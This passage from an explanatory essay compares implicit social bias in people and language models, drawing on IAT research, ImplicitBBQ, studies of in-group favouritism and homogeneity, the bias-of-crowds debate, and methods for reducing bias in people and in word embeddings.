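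Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on more groups in *ImplicitBBQ*. They took questions that named a group and replaced the name with a clue. For example, an old man and a young man became Person A, who has wrinkles, and Person B, who has smooth skin. The model must then say which one has trouble remembering things. Nothing in the story shows which, so the right answer is "unknown". Vedula and colleagues recruited 110 people to check which group each clue suggested, and kept 60 of 140 clues.

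On their bias scale, 0 means no lean and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0. The results for 11 models were as follows:

| | "Unknown", group named | "Unknown", clue only | Bias, group named | Bias, clue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight open-weight models (average) | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
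| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters, showed a clear gap. The closed models showed almost no gap in bias, though they too named someone much more often when they had only a clue. When the clue was irrelevant, such as owning a blue pen, the open-weight models almost always answered correctly, so the question format doesn't explain their gap.

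When the open-weight models named a person, they seem to have followed the stereotype about equally often whether they were given the group's name or only a clue. The bias score is the share of answers that name a person, multiplied by (2p − 1), where p is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype. With only a clue, the models named someone 73% of the time and scored 0.31, so p was about 71%. With the group named, they named someone 13% of the time and scored 0.05, so p was about 69%. These are rough estimates from averages, but they suggest that the clue mainly made the models answer more often when they should have declined.

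These models seem to have a single set of associations and a tendency to decline to answer when a prompt names a group. We therefore don't need to suppose that they have a second, hidden set. They are somewhat like a person who has learned which questions to avoid, and less like Frank, whose belief and association conflict.

The closed models also showed bias. On caste, where the open-weight models averaged 0.60 with clues, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15. Vedula and colleagues tested the closed models on only 600 questions, far fewer than the other models, and did not test the most capable closed models.

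### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Apsel and Jones gave models the word task for 15 of the 21 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning. These are the average scores:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 without, o3 with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Of the two large drops, Claude's is more informative because it comes from the same model with reasoning on and off. The OpenAI figures compare two models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning.

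Perhaps reasoning in Claude, like deliberation in a person, replaces a quick answer based on association with a considered one based on values. Earlier work that Apsel and Jones cite offers some support for this. Both people and models get worse at picking up hidden patterns in strings of letters when they have to put their reasoning into words.

To test the idea, Apsel and Jones used the neutral verbs from Hauser and Schwarz's experiment. When the models rated the verbs directly, their ratings of "provide" and similar verbs did not differ significantly from their ratings of "cause" and similar verbs. In the word task, they still tended to pair the "provide" group with good things and the "cause" group with bad ones. If reasoning replaces associations with considered judgements, it should have weakened these pairings, but it made no significant difference in any of the models, and the scores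 of the OpenAI and Claude models rose slightly.

Reasoning therefore probably lets some models apply what they learned about social stereotypes in post-training, rather than causing a general switch from association to judgement. Developers have no reason to train a model to avoid bias about a word like "cause". This explanation would also account for the differences between companies, since each trains its models differently. Among the stereotypes, reasoning made the most difference to the link between race and guilt, which is widely known to be offensive. It made almost no difference to the words for skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many harmless uses.

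The verbs are not a decisive test, however. Even with plenty of time, someone who had to write "cause" or "provide" beside an unpleasant word would probably choose "cause", because nothing is wrong with that choice. People who think carefully about a racial stereotype are also applying a value they learned, and they don't then distrust all their other associations. To show that people and models differ here, researchers would have to give people the same task with and without time to think. Apsel and Jones's result rules out only the simpler idea that reasoning alone moves answers from implicit to explicit judgement.

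Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias in other tasks either. *ImplicitBBQ* reports that asking the open-weight models to reason step by step cut their average bias with clues from 0.31 to 0.13, but Phi-4-mini's rose from 0.28 to 0.30. According to *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (2025), biased steps in a model's reasoning often lead to stereotyped answers.

### Dictating the pairing, as the IAT does

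In the word task, the model chooses which name goes with which word, whereas an IAT sets the pairings, as do two adaptations of it for models.

Lee and Lai told models to put men with careers and women with family, or the reverse, and then to categorise one name, such as "Steve". Since a model's response time means little, they counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its reasoning instead. In their illustration, the model uses 64 tokens to put Steve with careers and 192 to put him with family.

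This test covered the ten original WEAT comparisons. On average, o3-mini used 53% more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 8B also used more in most comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for flowers and insects, but in the race and gender comparisons it used more tokens when the rule followed the stereotype.

Claude's reasoning often identified the test. The term "IAT" appeared in 16% of it, and 88% considered whether the task had to do with bias. Lee and Lai think that safety training probably caused the reversal. This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often under the unstereotypical rule, where it used fewer tokens.

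Reasoning length is an awkward substitute for response time. People taking an IAT have to answer as fast as they can, and their delays suggest that an automatic response is interfering. The models had no time limit, and a longer chain of reasoning means more deliberation rather than less control. A model may use the extra tokens to check an unusual instruction. o3-mini also used more tokens when it had to pair insects with pleasant words, so the result shows that some pairings are less expected for the model. People's IAT scores support the same modest conclusion about people.

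Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, counted the errors language models made when matching words to categories. The models saw a word and chose between two pairings, and the right choice was the one containing the word's category. Half of the test used pairings such as "Male + Career" and "Female + Family", and the other half used "Male + Family" and "Female + Career". Cohen and Kincaid analysed refusals separately because an earlier test might have counted them as mistakes. The models gave a valid answer more than 98% of the time.

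On the career test, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate with the unstereotypical pairings, or about seven extra mistakes in 80 words. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, too small to distinguish from zero. Each half of the test had only 80 words per model, so Claude's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 17.3 points.

GPT-5's result doesn't rule out such associations. A person can get every item on an IAT right and still show a bias, because the score depends on speed. An error count would miss that bias, and it could miss any in GPT-5 for the same reason.

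### A real parallel or a test of knowledge

Lee and Lai argue that the word task measures a model's output, not the process that produces it, so it may have little to do with implicit bias in people. Bai and colleagues themselves warn against comparing its scores directly with IAT scores. Oldenhof and colleagues consider a task implicit in the psychological sense only if the process behind the answer is automatic. When researchers apply the word "implicit" to a model, they are mostly describing their method.

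A more basic objection is that the word task isn't very indirect. The prompt supplies two names and a list of words, and the association is the only reason it gives to prefer one name. Anyone given the task on paper might guess its purpose and fill in the expected answers. Many people in the Straattaal study apparently did this, since they sorted every word the stereotypical way. A high score may therefore show only that a model has learned the stereotype and treats the prompt as a request for it. A model needs to have learned stereotypes to recognise prejudice in a text, and Bai and colleagues accept that a model with no such associations might be unable to do so.

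The decision tasks are the best reply to this objection. A model that recommends the Black candidate for the secretarial job and the white candidate for the executive job has treated people differently because of their group, which is social bias whatever the word task measures. The dialect experiments are even stronger evidence because they don't name a group or offer a pair of names to sort, so the prompt does little to suggest that the user wants a stereotype.

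This reply is limited because, in most of these tasks, the model had almost nothing else to base a decision on. A person assigning two workshops to two strangers may also fall back on a stereotype. Vedula and colleagues also included versions of their stories with clues that gave the answer. On those, the open-weight models were right at least 93% of the time, and their average bias was only 0.03. So these models mostly used stereotypes to fill gaps in the evidence, not to override it. That could still do a lot of harm in hiring, where the evidence often doesn't separate the last few candidates.

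The decision tasks show that the models' bias affects what they do, but not that it has the same cause as the bias of someone who believes in equality. On the IAT, people's associations affect their responses even when they know what the test is about and would prefer to show no bias. Recognising the topic sometimes removes or reverses a model's bias, as it did when Llama 3 saw the names DeShawn and Jake, but in other cases it doesn't seem to be enough. Claude 3 Opus averaged 0.95 on the career test, although a model that has read about the IAT could easily recognise the purpose of a list that combines names like Julia and Ben with words about weddings and offices.

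## What people have that models lack, and the reverse

A person who looks down on another group may gain something from it, such as pride in their own group or less competition for jobs. A language model that pairs "Julia" with "wedding" gains nothing obvious. People also meet members of other groups face to face and sometimes suffer consequences for misjudging them. Each person is one of millions, whereas a single model may answer millions of people. Any of these differences could limit the comparison.

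### Favouring one's own side

Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group. They showed paintings by Klee and Kandinsky to teenage boys in Bristol, then told each boy which painter he preferred, though they had actually sorted the boys into the two groups at random. Each boy then divided points, worth small sums of money, between two other boys. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he couldn't give himself anything.

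The boys gave more points to their own group. One set of options ranged from 19 points for a boy in their own group and 25 for a boy in the other, down to 7 and 1. A boy who cared only about his own group's winnings would choose 19 and 25, but some accepted fewer points for their group in order to stay ahead of the other.

Psychologists call these minimal groups, because they have no history and their members never meet. Nobody had written about the Klee group, so the boys can't have learned this bias by reading about it. Social identity theory, which Tajfel helped develop, explains this bias by motive. People take some self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they like to see those groups come out ahead, and they become more hostile to outsiders who seem to threaten them.

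Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for something similar in 77 language models (*Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, 2024). They had each model write about 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate program labelled the sentences positive, neutral or negative. Of the 56 models they could prompt with only "We are" or "They are", all but four were more positive about "we", and all but six were more negative about "they".

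They ran the same analysis on sentences from web text of the kind used to train models, and on real conversations between people and chatbots. In this table, 1 would mean no difference between "we" and "they":

| | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" compared with "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" compared with "we" |
|---|---|---|
| Web text written by people | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models given only the two words | 1.93 | 2.15 |
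| Chatbots in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 |

If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, odds 1.93 times as high would make 45% of its "We are" sentences positive. The models' average is higher than that of web text, but a few models with extremely hostile output raise it, and most of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the text.

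This looks like the favouritism of the Klee group, but it is unclear whom "we" refers to. GPT-2 generated a description of "a group of talented young people", and BLOOM generated an apology to a customer for an inconvenience. Companies and clubs often introduce themselves on the web with "We are", in flattering terms. So part of the gap may reflect the kinds of page on which each phrase appears, not hostility between groups.

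Further training also changed which group the models favored. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on tweets by Republicans, it wrote that "they" were "the evil Democrats who have failed America". When they instead trained it on tweets by Democrats, it called "them" "just as despicable as Trump supporters". Across the models trained this way, the odds ratio for positive sentences rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and the one for negative sentences from 1.83 to 6.50.

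They then repeated the training on GPT-2 after removing half or all of the tweets' positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them". Removing half made little difference. Removing all brought both biases down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or lower, and the warmth towards "we" almost disappeared.

*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the study, concludes that the models probably picked up these prejudices from their training data. The experiment with the tweets supports this, and so does a result from Chinese models. Written Mandarin has a separate word for "they" when everyone in the group is female. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) reports that several models wrote more toxic sentences with this word than with the ordinary "they". Both words refer to outsiders,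 so a motive to favour one's own group can't easily explain the difference, whereas copying how people write about women would.

A model can also take on a group membership because a prompt tells it to. In the Dutch study of Straattaal, Qwen3-30B seemed to lean against the stereotypes. Oldenhof and colleagues attribute this to the prompts that told it to answer as a Straattaal speaker, since its ratings were neutral under the other prompts. The boys in Tajfel's experiments became loyal to their groups almost as quickly, but they were making their own choices about how to divide money between real people, while Qwen had been told whose opinions to give.

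The evidence so far suggests that models copy human group bias. But it comes mostly from older models that had learned only to predict text, so it is weak evidence about systems trained to pursue goals over many steps. A better test would put such a system in a newly invented group, let it divide something it needs for its task, and see whether it gives up some of its own success to keep the other group behind. Even then, the system might be imitating accounts of Tajfel's experiment. Researchers could check for this by varying the threat from the other group without mentioning threat, since a system defending its group should respond to the change, while one repeating a familiar story might not.

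A hostile sentence about "them" can hurt its target whether a person or a model wrote it. The difference between people and models matters more for predicting what will change the bias. Filtering tweets reduced the bias in GPT-2, but it wouldn't remove a person's interest in seeing their own side win.

### Meetings, pictures and mistakes

Llama 3.1 405B learned from very roughly 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old may have encountered. This is probably the largest measurable difference between people and models, but it may matter less for bias than for general knowledge. Trhlik and colleagues trained small models on about as much text as a child encounters, and the models still picked up stereotypes. Yahia and colleagues found that most of a small model's bias appeared in the first 7% of its training.

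Something similar may be true of people. In *The Bias of Crowds*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017) point out that young children's implicit biases are indistinguishable from those of adults, who have had decades more experience. Not every measure shows this, since children increasingly draw scientists as men as they grow up.

People can also learn a lasting stereotype from very few words, as children did after hearing a short picture book about Zarpies. A chat model can use a statement about Zarpies in its prompt, but it normally loses the information when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it for later prompts or includes it in further training.

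A person's bias affects how much contact they have with the people it concerns. If a manager has one bad experience with an employee from a minority group and never hires from that group again, the manager won't meet the good employees who would have corrected the impression. During pretraining, a model that has begun to associate a group with crime still gets the same text it would have otherwise, including any text that contradicts the association.

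A model learns only from what someone chose to write. It can't ask a question or notice that a new colleague is nothing like the description, so models may not be easier to correct than people. In pretraining, misjudging someone also has no consequences for the model, which is penalized only for assigning too low a probability to the next word. If a newspaper calls an innocent man a thief, pretraining teaches the model to predict "thief".

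Later training can add consequences, such as a low rating for a prejudiced answer. An employer who rejects a good candidate and watches a competitor hire her faces a different kind of consequence. But employers often don't find out what happened to the people they turned away, so people learn from experience less reliably than it may appear.

Developers have gone further in adding pictures to models than any other part of human experience. In *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, stereotyped people more when their faces looked more distinctively Black or feminine. A model that reads only the words "Black woman" can't distinguish between Black women in this way.

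This narrows the difference in source, although a model trained on millions of photographs of bankers still has no experience of working with one. It may also help with the problem that text predicts picture-based IATs poorly. But it is no reason to expect fairer models, because Guilbeault and colleagues found that online images link occupations with one sex even more strongly than online text does.

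### Different routes to the same stereotype

If people's biases draw on more than text, their associations might be structured differently from a model's, even when both lead to the same stereotype. Abramski and colleagues built word networks from free associations, which can be used to examine this structure. People and three older models shared gender stereotypes but differed on religion and politics. The researchers also traced the paths by which one word led to another.

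In both the human network and the one for Haiku, an Anthropic model, paths that followed a stereotype were short, such as those from "feminine" to "compassionate" and from "masculine" to "forceful". The paths from "feminine" to "forceful" and from "masculine" to "compassionate" passed through more words. Many of those words had to do with sex in the human network, but none did in Haiku's.

Abramski and colleagues conclude that human biases often involve feeling, while the models' biases are "largely structural and probabilistic". They argue that the human paths from "feminine" to "forceful" pass through more negative words than Haiku's do. But they also report that Haiku's paths show the same negative pattern, with words such as "bitchy" and "pushy". The remaining difference is that Haiku's paths lack references to sex, which developers could have trained out of a chat assistant. This is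 not good evidence that the human associations contain emotion and the model's don't. A list of words also can't show whether anyone felt something while writing it.

The stereotypes also differed in strength. In people, stereotypes about women and men were almost equally strong. Mistral and Haiku had stronger ones about women, and Llama 3 had stronger ones about men. Haiku also linked "courageous" more closely with "female" than with "male". The models therefore share no single pattern to compare with the human one, even on gender, where people and models agree most.

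The political results are less secure than the others because they depend on the method of calculation. Some words have many more connections than others, so Abramski and colleagues had to rescale the activation that each word received. Two common ways to do this are to divide the values by their sum or by the square root of the sum of their squares. Both gave similar patterns for gender, religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation. For politics, the second method made it look as if people felt every emotion more strongly about Republicans, including both joy and sadness.

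The researchers considered that implausible and chose the first method, which agreed better with a theory of emotions. The choice is reasonable, but they made it after seeing both results, and the finding that people show more trust in Democrats while models show more trust in Republicans depends on it. The differences over religion are better evidence that people and models diverge. Output from Mistral and Llama 3 was more positive about Muslims than about Christians, the reverse of the human pattern.

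The networks also differ in who gave the answers, which affects every comparison between them. For each starting word, about 100 people gave the human answers, while each model answered 100 times. The human network therefore describes a population, but it is harder to say whether a model's network does.

### The bias of crowds

Psychologists have a similar problem with people, because the IAT works better for groups than for individuals. Regional average scores are associated with large differences in outcomes such as health and police use of force. In 2017, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg proposed that implicit tests measure situations more than persons. They argued that a test picks up how easily an idea comes to mind, which depends partly on a person's surroundings. They called this idea the "bias of crowds", after the "wisdom of crowds", in which many poor guesses average out to a good one.

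Their best illustration is a study on 18 American campuses that tried nine ways of reducing implicit racial bias. All nine worked at first, but none of the effects lasted. The campus averages returned to their old levels, but most students did not return to their own earlier scores, as they would have if each had a fixed attitude. Campus averages on the two occasions correlated at 0.72, while individual students' scores correlated at only 0.25. When the researchers shuffled the students into random "campuses", the correlation between campus averages fell to about 0.25, so the real campuses did differ.

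Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that implicit bias belongs to individuals and that the test measures it badly. Averages look stable because averaging removes the error. When they removed the most biased students from the high-scoring campuses and the least biased from the low-scoring ones, the averages became less stable. They also averaged IAT scores by day of the week. Bias was highest on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and these differences were tiny but extremely stable, with a correlation of 0.95. They argued that the rival theory's reasoning would therefore make implicit bias mainly a property of days of the week, which they considered absurd.

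In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (2021), Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg accept the statistics and say that their theory already included them. In their example, students who walk past a Confederate monument every day would keep getting high scores, and anyone who removed them from the data would think that individual attitudes had explained the campus average. A tiny difference between weekdays could matter if it predicted discrimination across a whole country.

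A calculation shows how both sides can be right about the campuses. Suppose 100 students on each campus take the test twice. Let 1.7% of the variation in scores come from differences between campuses, 23.3% from lasting differences between students on the same campus, and 75% from whatever changes between sittings. The individual scores will correlate at 0.017 + 0.233 = 0.25. Averaging divides everything except the campus differences by 100, so the averages will correlate at:

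(0.017 + 0.233/100) / (0.017 + 0.983/100) = 0.72

The study found these correlations, although in this example the campus accounts for less than 2% of the variation between students. A place can have a very stable average that is still almost no help in predicting the bias of the next person we meet there. The figures also don't show why the campuses differ. A monument could bring certain ideas to mind, or students who are already more biased could enrol at the same universities.

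The link between slavery in 1860 and bias today suggests that places play some role in bias. *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, a set of slides on this research, reports a correlation of 0.37 for counties and 0.64 for states. Present-day segregation, poverty and lack of social mobility partly account for the link. No current resident was alive in 1860, so something about these places must have carried the difference forward, whether their institutions or what parents taught their children.

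### Is a model more like a person or a population?

A word embedding is easy to compare with a crowd because it combines text from many writers, much as a campus average combines data from many students. A model that has only been pretrained resembles a crowd in another way, because it can continue either a Republican's tweet or a Democrat's.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Mohammad Atari and colleagues treated a model as another country in the World Values Survey and compared its answers with national averages from 94,278 people in 65 nations. But these averages leave out the disagreement among people within each country, which is a defining feature of a population.

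Chat models often give much less varied answers than a crowd of people does. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) compared four models with people from various identity groups and found that the models' answers were more alike on every question and almost every measure of variety. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five options when asked the same multiple-choice question 100 times. The paper suggests that post-training is the likely reason. If so, the comparison with a crowd fits a pretrained model better than a chat assistant.

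However, a model can produce a very wide range of responses. In the free-association study, Llama 3's network had about 547,000 links between words, compared with about 317,000 in the human network and about 65,000 in Haiku's. The human figure is probably too low, because Abramski and colleagues dropped the many answers that only one person gave.

Even a model with varied answers would lack the lasting differences between individuals found in a crowd. In the campus example, 23.3% of the variation came from such differences between students. When the same model answers the same prompt 100 times, none of the variation does. The answers differ only by chance, so they are more like one person's answers on 100 different days than the answers of 100 people.

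Researchers try to make up for what models lack by telling them to answer as, say, a 60-year-old farmer. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, tested whether this works on survey questions. They found that the model's answers to each question were close together and matched only a small part of the population, but that part changed unpredictably from question to question. They call this "machine bias". It contradicts both the view that models can stand in for the public and the view that they consistently represent one part of it, such as educated liberals.

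*Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), a French blog post about an early version of the study, quotes its finding that social factors "only marginally make the LLM answers budge". The changes didn't match the real differences between social groups. So a model might answer like a pensioner on taxes and like a student on immigration, and still do so when told that it is a farmer. It would be unusual for a person to hold that mixture of views, or for a whole population to share it.

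Matching the average answer to every question wouldn't be enough either. Suppose half of a population answers yes to two questions and the other half answers no to both. A model that independently answers yes to each question half the time matches both averages, but half of its pairs of answers combine a yes with a no, which no one in the population did. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) introduces a measure of this mismatch and applies it to World Values Survey questions from five countries. It shows that close agreement with people's average answers doesn't guarantee that a model's answers fit together as people's do. The results also depended on the method, including whether the model reasoned before answering.

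A model may still be able to estimate how a population's answers divide, even if its own answers don't divide the same way. *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses* asks a model directly what share of people would choose each answer to a polling question, instead of asking it to answer as a respondent. One person can also estimate how a group would answer.

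If 100 hiring managers have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one may do better with another. But if all 100 use the same model, the applicant may face the same prejudice every time. In this respect, a widely used assistant is more like one person making many decisions than a population.

### Making some groups look all alike

A loss of variety does more harm if it affects some groups more than others. People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Psychologists first attributed this to group membership, but later studies suggested that status also matters. Members of dominant groups show the pattern, but members of subordinate groups often see members of their own group as more alike than members of the dominant group.

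This makes it an interesting test for a model, which belongs to none of the groups. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, asked GPT-3.5 for 52,000 stories, biographies and other texts of about 30 words each about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. For each prompt, they turned the 500 resulting texts into embeddings and compared all 124,750 pairs.

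Texts about white Americans were the most varied. Pairs of texts about African Americans were 0.33 standard deviations more similar than pairs about white Americans, and the difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. A difference of 0.33 means a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans roughly 60% of the time. The difference between women and men was only 0.04, and there was no gender difference among texts about white Americans. Six other ways of measuring similarity gave the same overall results for race and gender.

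So a model that belongs to no group can reproduce a bias that psychologists once explained by group membership. The direction of the bias also fits the later explanation, since groups with less status came out as more uniform. But people may show this bias because the powerful give less attention to the less powerful, and GPT-3.5 doesn't have limited attention to reserve for the powerful.

The texts suggest another cause. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice", and both had a compassionate hero who overcame stereotypes. There is nothing hostile in this. Writers seldom mention that a character is white, but often mention that one is Black when race is part of the story. The words "African American man" may therefore have led the model to write about race, while "white American man" left the subject open. Lee and colleagues could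 have tested this by using names instead of racial labels.

Other models show similar patterns. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models describe themselves as people of various genders and ethnicities. The descriptions were especially uniform for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people, and among the most varied for men. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), an overview of variety in models' output, links this uniformity to models' tendency to leave minorities out altogether when a prompt doesn't specify a group.

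Whether models describe social groups with less variety than people do depends on which people, and on how those people express themselves. *Comparing diversity, negativity, and stereotypes in Chinese-language AI technologies* collected descriptions of 240 Chinese social groups from language models and from the search engine Baidu, whose suggested completions come from what its users type. The models' descriptions were much more varied. People asked to write at length about a group would probably give more varied descriptions than a list of popular searches does. But people often learn about unfamiliar groups from search suggestions and headlines, and a model may give a more varied picture than those do.

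## Reducing bias in people and in models

If people and models are biased in the same way, a remedy for one should have some effect on the other. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning five interventions that psychologists had validated in people into procedures for language models. The models received them as examples in the prompt, as extra training, or as guidance for revising their own answers. Across three models and five bias tests, the two best approaches both included revision. Average bias fell to as little as 2%, with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Bias on dimensions that the procedures hadn't covered fell by up to 14.8%.

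Advice meant to reduce bias in people can also help models, though perhaps for a different reason. A model can apply a written procedure to every answer, while a person has to remember it and want to use it.

### Changing associations

Interventions to reduce bias in people have a poor record. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai et al., 2014) compared 17 ways of reducing people's implicit preference for white over Black people, and eight worked. The most effective ones involved participants personally or linked Black people with good things and white people with bad ones. The benefits extended only weakly to preferences about Asian and Hispanic people.

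The follow-up, *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (2016), was the campus study described earlier. It tested nine interventions on 6,321 participants, and the effects had disappeared when the researchers retested participants several hours to several days later. One of the nine was a sham that also lowered scores at first, so an immediate drop doesn't prove that anyone's associations have changed.

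*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Nearly two-thirds of the research concerned relations between groups, and the rest covered subjects such as health. The studies compared different procedures, so the researchers inferred the missing comparisons. For example, if procedure A lowers scores by 0.3 more than doing nothing, and procedure B by 0.1 more, then A should lower scores by 0.2 more than B.

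Procedures that tried to directly weaken an association lowered implicit scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person who had gone through the procedure would score lower than one who hadn't about 56% of the time. Their effect on behaviour was only 0.10 standard deviations. Making people feel threatened had a larger effect on behaviour (0.39, based on just six procedures) but no detectable effect on implicit scores.

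Forscher and colleagues also tested whether the change a procedure makes to implicit scores then changes behaviour, and found no sign that it does. This is weaker evidence against implicit bias as a cause than it sounds. Even if the highest correlation between IAT scores and behaviour estimated in the reviews described earlier, 0.24, were entirely causal, lowering scores by 0.23 standard deviations would change behaviour by only about 0.06 standard deviations (0.23 × 0.24). Only 63 samples had the data for this test, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. But an employer who wants less discrimination would still have little reason to pay for such a small change.

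The studies provide much less evidence about longer programmes, because only 3% of the samples went through intensive procedures with several sessions. Also, 82% of the samples consisted entirely of university students.

In machine learning, the first well-known attempt to remove associations also changed a score more than it changed the bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, took the differences between the embeddings of ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and combined them into a single gender direction, g. If g and every embedding have a length of 1, then w·g is the cosine between a word w and g, and it measures how far the word leans towards one sex. They removed the lean from words that aren't gendered by definition:

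w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The numerator subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along the gender direction, and the denominator restores the vector's length to 1. The method removes the gender component from "nurse" but not from "mother".

People judged 19% of the embedding's analogies to be stereotyped before this change and 6% after it. For the analogy "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding gave "nurse" and the new one gave "physician". The new embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning.

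Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that most of the bias remained after the correction. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 that had leaned most strongly female, and used a program to sort the corrected embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction. A classifier trained on 1,000 formerly biased words predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy.

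A made-up example with three numbers per word shows why. Let the first number be gender:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Cosine between them | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Neither word leans female any more, but the two are still close together. In a real embedding, "nurse" also stays near "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program that learns to give one of these words a lower score will tend to give the others lower scores too. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed this indirect bias, and found, for example, that gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". They reported that their correction helped in that case, but they had no general measure of how much indirect bias remained.

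In both people and embeddings, researchers changed a test result without removing the bias they cared about. People's scores drifted back within days, while the edits to embeddings were permanent but had left most of the bias in place.

Methods for language models have improved since then. *StereoSet*, a common test, measures how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than its opposite, so a score of 50% counts as unbiased. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports a method that brought scores for every type of bias on this test to around 50% and left the models' other abilities almost intact. Bias also fell on a second test without further training. But both tests compare stereotypical sentences with alternatives, and Gonen and Goldberg's result is a reason to check for bias in other ways too.

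Correcting one bias can affect others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four methods on ten models, from changing the prompt to editing the model itself, and found that reducing one type of bias often changed others, sometimes for the worse. In people, by contrast, the benefits for one group mostly just did not extend to other groups.

### Changing the examples

Counter-stereotypical examples were among the interventions that worked in the 2014 comparison. Johnson explains why they might work on a machine too. She imagines a program trained on everyone who has run for the US presidency, which judges whether someone looks presidential from their skin tone and how feminine their clothes are. It would reject a woman in a dress. If the examples included many female presidents, feminine clothing would no longer help the program predict the answer.

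As Johnson points out, we can't fix people's bias simply by electing more women, because the bias is part of what stops women from being elected. A developer can directly change the text a model learns from. If "he" appears in 90 of 100 sentences about engineers and "she" in 10, adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun reversed gives 100 of each. Trhlik and colleagues reduced bias in small models this way. But the method changes only words on a list, so if the engineers in the text have beards and the nurses wear dresses, the copies will keep those details.

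People see a few counter-stereotypical examples in a laboratory and then go back to the same campus, television and jobs. According to Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Calvin Lai, who worked on all three studies of people above, expects that attitudes would shift if encounters with such examples became typical. His expectation fits the "bias of crowds" theory, in which surroundings keep bringing the same ideas to mind, but brief experiments can't test it.

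Reductions in bias may therefore last longer in models than in people only because a model's training stops. A fairer comparison would train a model on rebalanced text, then on the original text, and measure how quickly the bias returned. If it did return, people and models would be more alike in this respect than they now appear.

### Teaching norms

Families and schools teach people that prejudice is wrong, and developers teach models something similar in post-training. In several of the studies described earlier, post-training reduced models' stated bias much more than the bias measured by indirect tests. Brief interventions in people have instead changed implicit scores more than stated views. None of those in the 2014 and 2016 studies reliably changed people's stated racial preferences, and Forscher and colleagues found that stated views changed less, and less consistently, than implicit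 scores.

This may only be because post-training works on the answers users see, while psychologists designed many of these interventions to lower implicit scores. A closer human counterpart to post-training is the years people spend learning that prejudice is wrong. After those years, someone like Frank can sincerely hold egalitarian beliefs and still have the old associations, which is much closer to what happens in models.

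*A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results from extra training against bias. The models became less biased on both direct and indirect tests. However, a model must still know a stereotype to choose its opposite, and the study concludes that the models had learned to correct a bias once it was identified but had not unlearned it.

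Wanting to avoid prejudice doesn't seem to be enough to reduce people's bias. In the 2016 follow-up, this motivation made no reliable difference to how well the interventions worked. In the 2014 comparison, giving people a strategy for overriding their bias changed their implicit preferences, but asking them to consider egalitarian values did not.

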